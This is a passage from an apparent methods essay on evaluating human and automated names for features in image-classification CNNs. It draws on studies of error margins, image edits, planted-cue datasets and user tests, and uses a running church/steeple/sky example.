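The rule for confirming a name ignores pictures that don't match the name, so it can't reject a name that is too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this using a neuron that responds to pets, with six pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Name | Pictures of the thing that activate the neuron | Activating pictures that show the thing | Overlap |
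|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 100% | 67% | 0.67 |
| cat | 100% | 33% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |

The overlap is again intersection over union, calculated over pictures instead of pixels, and it is the only column in which "pet" alone gets the best score. Dalal and colleagues' rule uses the first percentage, which is also perfect for "dog". Under this rule, the name "soccer field" would be accepted for a filter that responds to grass, because nearly every picture of a soccer field contains grass. "Steeple" could be accepted for a filter that responds to sky, as it could in the TCAV test. The question put to Bau and colleagues' raters corresponds to the second percentage, which is the same for "animal" and "pet".

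Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of how well a name fits a feature by making correct names too narrow or too broad. Only five measures passed both tests, including the overlap and the correlation between a feature's response and the presence of the named thing.

Newer tests use an image generator to make the matching pictures. *CoSy* (2024) compares a neuron's response to generated pictures of the named thing with its response to ordinary photographs, and *LINE* (2026) uses the same test to evaluate its own names. A researcher could also generate pictures that are hard to find, such as a steeple in front of a forest. But neither of *CoSy*'s two scores is among the five that passed. Both measure how much more strongly the neuron responds to the matching pictures, and a grass filter would respond strongly to generated soccer fields too.

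### How often non-matching pictures activate a feature

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, examined the non-matching pictures more closely. For each name, they calculated how many non-matching Google pictures exceeded 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's maximum response. They call this percentage the error margin. To see whether the margins held elsewhere, they repeated the calculation with 1,050 pictures from ADE20K, the annotated collection on which they had also trained the network. Workers on Mechanical Turk first added missing annotations. These are some of the results for the 20% threshold:

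| Name | Non-matching Google pictures above the threshold | Non-matching ADE20K pictures above it |
|---|---|---|
| buffet | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| crosswalk | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| central reservation | 58.0% | 34.3% |
| building and dome | 45.1% | 5.9% |

For "buffet" and "crosswalk", the margin from Google was too low by more than half. Part of the problem with "buffet" may be that the word can mean a table of food or a sideboard. Across 33 names and four thresholds, the rate on ADE20K was significantly lower in 72 of 132 comparisons. Dalal and colleagues then ran a combined test, which also found lower rates, but this result was almost certain because the test included only the names that had passed the first test.

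They also misinterpret the 12.4% margin, which is the share of pictures without a buffet for which the neuron exceeds the threshold. They take it to mean that "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of the cases where the neuron exceeds the threshold, but that share also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 pictures show a buffet and the neuron exceeds the threshold for 14 of them. It also exceeds the threshold for 12.4% of the other 980, which is about 121 pictures. About 90% of the 135 pictures above the threshold then show no buffet.

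A recent replication had similar problems. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied the 2023 method to a different network and a different image collection, SUN2012. They confirmed names for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of those names passed the statistical test. The share of non-matching pictures that activated a neuron still ranged from 23% for "crosswalk" to 78% for "fence".

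Six of the 32 neurons are named "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scenes the network learned to recognise. Some of these neurons may respond to snow, to a jagged outline or to the sky above the peaks. Pictures of snowy mountains usually contain all three, so they cannot show which one a neuron responds to.

The non-matching pictures can give a hint about a missing name. In the 2023 study, the crosswalk neuron also activated on pictures without a crosswalk. Several of these showed other parts of roads, and several showed bushes. For the church, the non-matching pictures would have to include plain sky to give such a hint.

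Applying this check to *Deep Reveal* takes an extra step, because the program forms each cluster map from a single picture. A researcher would have to keep the same filters and weights and compute their weighted average for each new picture. The filters may not respond in the same place in the new pictures, which would suggest that the cluster never had one meaning.

### Removing the sky and then the steeple

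Editing a picture can change one thing at a time, whereas new pictures differ from the original in many ways. In the church picture, a researcher could replace the sky with wooded hills, remove the steeple, or do both. The next table shows how four idealised features would respond, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Picture | Responds to sky | Responds to steeples | Responds to a steeple's edge against the sky | Responds to either sky or steeples |
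|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hills instead of sky | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Steeple removed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Both changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four features respond equally to the original, and an annotator might call each of them "steeple". With only the first edit, a feature that responds to sky looks the same as one that responds to the edge. The version with both edits is needed for the last column, where neither edit alone has any effect.

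The class score, by contrast, indicates whether the sky mattered for the prediction. Suppose the score for "church" is 12 for the original image, 9 without the sky, 7 without the steeple and 6 without both. Removing the sky lowers the score by 3 points and removing the steeple lowers it by 5, but removing both lowers it by 6 instead of 8. Because the two effects overlap, the drops don't translate directly into separate weights for the sky and the steeple.

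Replacing the sky also changes every other feature that responds to it, so the change in the score can't be attributed to one cluster map. To isolate that map, a researcher could run the edited picture through the network, copy the values of the map's filters, and insert them into the calculation for the original picture. If the score then falls by 3, these filters account for the change. If it hardly moves, the sky affects the prediction mainly through other features.

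Edited pictures can be unlike anything in the training data. Replacing the sky with a grey patch may lower the score because the training pictures had no such patches, rather than because the network relied on the sky. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, point out that retraining the network on edited pictures doesn't solve this, because it produces a different network from the one being explained.

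Realistic edits have problems too. If a researcher removes a steeple and fills the gap with sky, the edit tests two changes at once, and a feature that responds to sky could respond more strongly. To check whether editing itself affects the response when sky is replaced with hills, the researcher can also replace the sky with a different sky or edit an equally large area elsewhere. If a new sky lowers the response as much as hills do, the editing itself probably caused the drop. Using several kinds of replacement makes it less likely that the result depends on something peculiar to hills.

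### Planting the cue

No one knows which cue the church network actually uses, so researchers can only check the names given to its features indirectly. They can avoid this problem by training a network on pictures in which only one of two cues helps predict the class.

Yang and Kim built such a collection, BAM, by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 pictures, so knowing the object doesn't help predict the scene. They trained one network to recognise the objects and another to recognise the scenes, then removed either the object or the scene from the pictures.

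| Pictures | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 10%, so each network depends only on what it learned to recognise. Yang and Kim also varied how useful an object was. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests during training, removing the dog from those pictures lowered accuracy from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten scenes, removing them lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%.

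They used these networks to test the importance scores in explanations. Grad-CAM, on which the weights in *Deep Reveal* are based, was among the best methods at giving the object less importance in the scene network. Some other methods highlighted the dog similarly whether or not it mattered.

Yang and Kim's two networks would suit a naming experiment, although Yang and Kim did not collect names themselves. Annotators would see the regions each network highlights in the same picture of a dog in a bedroom. If they wrote "dog" equally often for both networks, the names would depend more on the picture than on the network. A few answers of "dog" for the scene network could still be correct, because it may have a filter that responds to dogs but has little effect on its classification.

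Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, object that BAM's pictures look artificial and make people suspect the background. Their own generator, Two4Two, draws two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. They differ mainly in the position of their legs. In borderline cases colour helps, because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Block shape is also associated with the class but doesn't help in borderline cases, and background colour is unrelated to the class.

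A network does not necessarily use every available cue, so Sixt and colleagues changed one property at a time and counted how often the prediction switched to the other animal. The prediction switched for 41.7% of changes to the legs, 7.1% of changes to the animal's colour, 3.9% of changes to the blocks and 2.6% of changes to the background. Changing a property unrelated to the class can still flip some predictions, so an experiment that replaces the sky needs a similar baseline. Changing the colour moved the score in a consistent direction, while changing the background moved it at random.

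Sixt and colleagues then asked 240 people which of five properties affected the network's predictions, and analysed 192 responses. Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation. The simplest was a grid of pictures sorted by the network's output. The second showed how a picture would have to change to alter the prediction. The third showed groups of example pictures, highlighting the areas that activated the same part of the network, and is the closest of the three to naming highlighted regions.

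| Explanation | Correct answers, all properties | Animal's colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Altered pictures | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Highlighted areas | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

People who saw highlighted areas did worse than guessing, which would give 50%. Some explained that the whole animal was highlighted, which could have meant its colour, shape or posture. Participants did not do significantly better overall with the altered pictures than with the sorted ones. They did worse on the background, because the program that altered the animals also changed the background very slightly. Of the 21 participants who said they had noticed this, 12 concluded that the background mattered. An edited church picture could mislead annotators in the same way.

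Because nobody knows anything about Peekies before the study, they allow a fair test of the explanations but are poorly suited to testing the effect of class knowledge. To test the steeple error, a researcher could train a network on photographs in which churches stand under grey skies and everything else under blue ones. After editing the photographs to confirm that the network uses the sky, the researcher would count how often annotators fail to mention it. This would measure the rate of missing names, which the church example cannot do, although the result would apply directly only to that network.

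### Features with no single right name

Like heatmaps, outlines show only where a feature responds. In one example from Bau and colleagues, their program named a filter "crosswalk" that a person had called "horizontal lines". Both names fit pictures of crosswalks. Testing the filter on pictures of shutters or bookshelves would show whether stripes alone are enough to make it respond.

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) replaces object names with measurable properties such as texture, and studies how neurons respond to patches of farm pictures, many of them mostly background. Of 48,013 neuron-property pairs, 27.4% passed a test on new pictures. Measures of edges and texture passed most often. The pass rate averaged 40.2% in the middle layers but 12.0% in the deep ones, so simple properties leave much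 of what deep features do unexplained.

They also cite a model that learned to classify pictures of plants from eight background pixels and was right 49% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance. Eight pixels can show a colour but hardly an object, so an annotator who named a leaf or a disease would be wrong however carefully they looked.

A feature that responds to the edge between steeple and sky is harder to name. In the region with 70% sky and 20% steeple, the outlines would give the name "sky", but the feature wouldn't respond to open sky. "Steeple" is also wrong, since a steeple in front of hills wouldn't activate the feature. "Steeple against the sky" would be accurate, but a program that sorts answers into single words would probably count it as "steeple".

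Other features respond to several unrelated things. Suppose 50% of a filter's marked pixels are sky, 40% are snow and 10% are something else. Suppose also that the pictures contain twice as many sky pixels as marked pixels, and the same number of snow pixels as marked pixels. The overlap is then 0.20 for "sky", 0.25 for "snow" and 0.29 for "sky or snow". *Network Dissection* would name the filter "snow" and leave out sky. Allowing combined names fixes this, but a long enough list of alternatives can fit almost any filter by chance, so a combined name should also be tested on pictures that were not used to choose it.

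Sometimes a name fits a group of features better than any one of them. In the error-margin study by Dalal and colleagues, 21.9% of pictures without a skyscraper pushed one of the "skyscraper" neurons above the 20% threshold, but only 3.0% did so for three such neurons at once, and 0.9% for four. The group also misses more skyscrapers. At least 99% of skyscraper pictures produced some response in the single neuron, but only 81% did in all four. A name might likewise fit a cluster map better than a single filter if the cluster's filters respond to related things, but *Deep Reveal* groups filters by where they respond, so they may have nothing else in common.

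These features also affect the naming matrix. If the researcher must file every region under "sky" or "steeple", an annotator who names a mixed region will often seem wrong, although no single word would have been right. The matrix therefore needs a separate row for mixed regions, and annotators need to be able to give more than one name or none.
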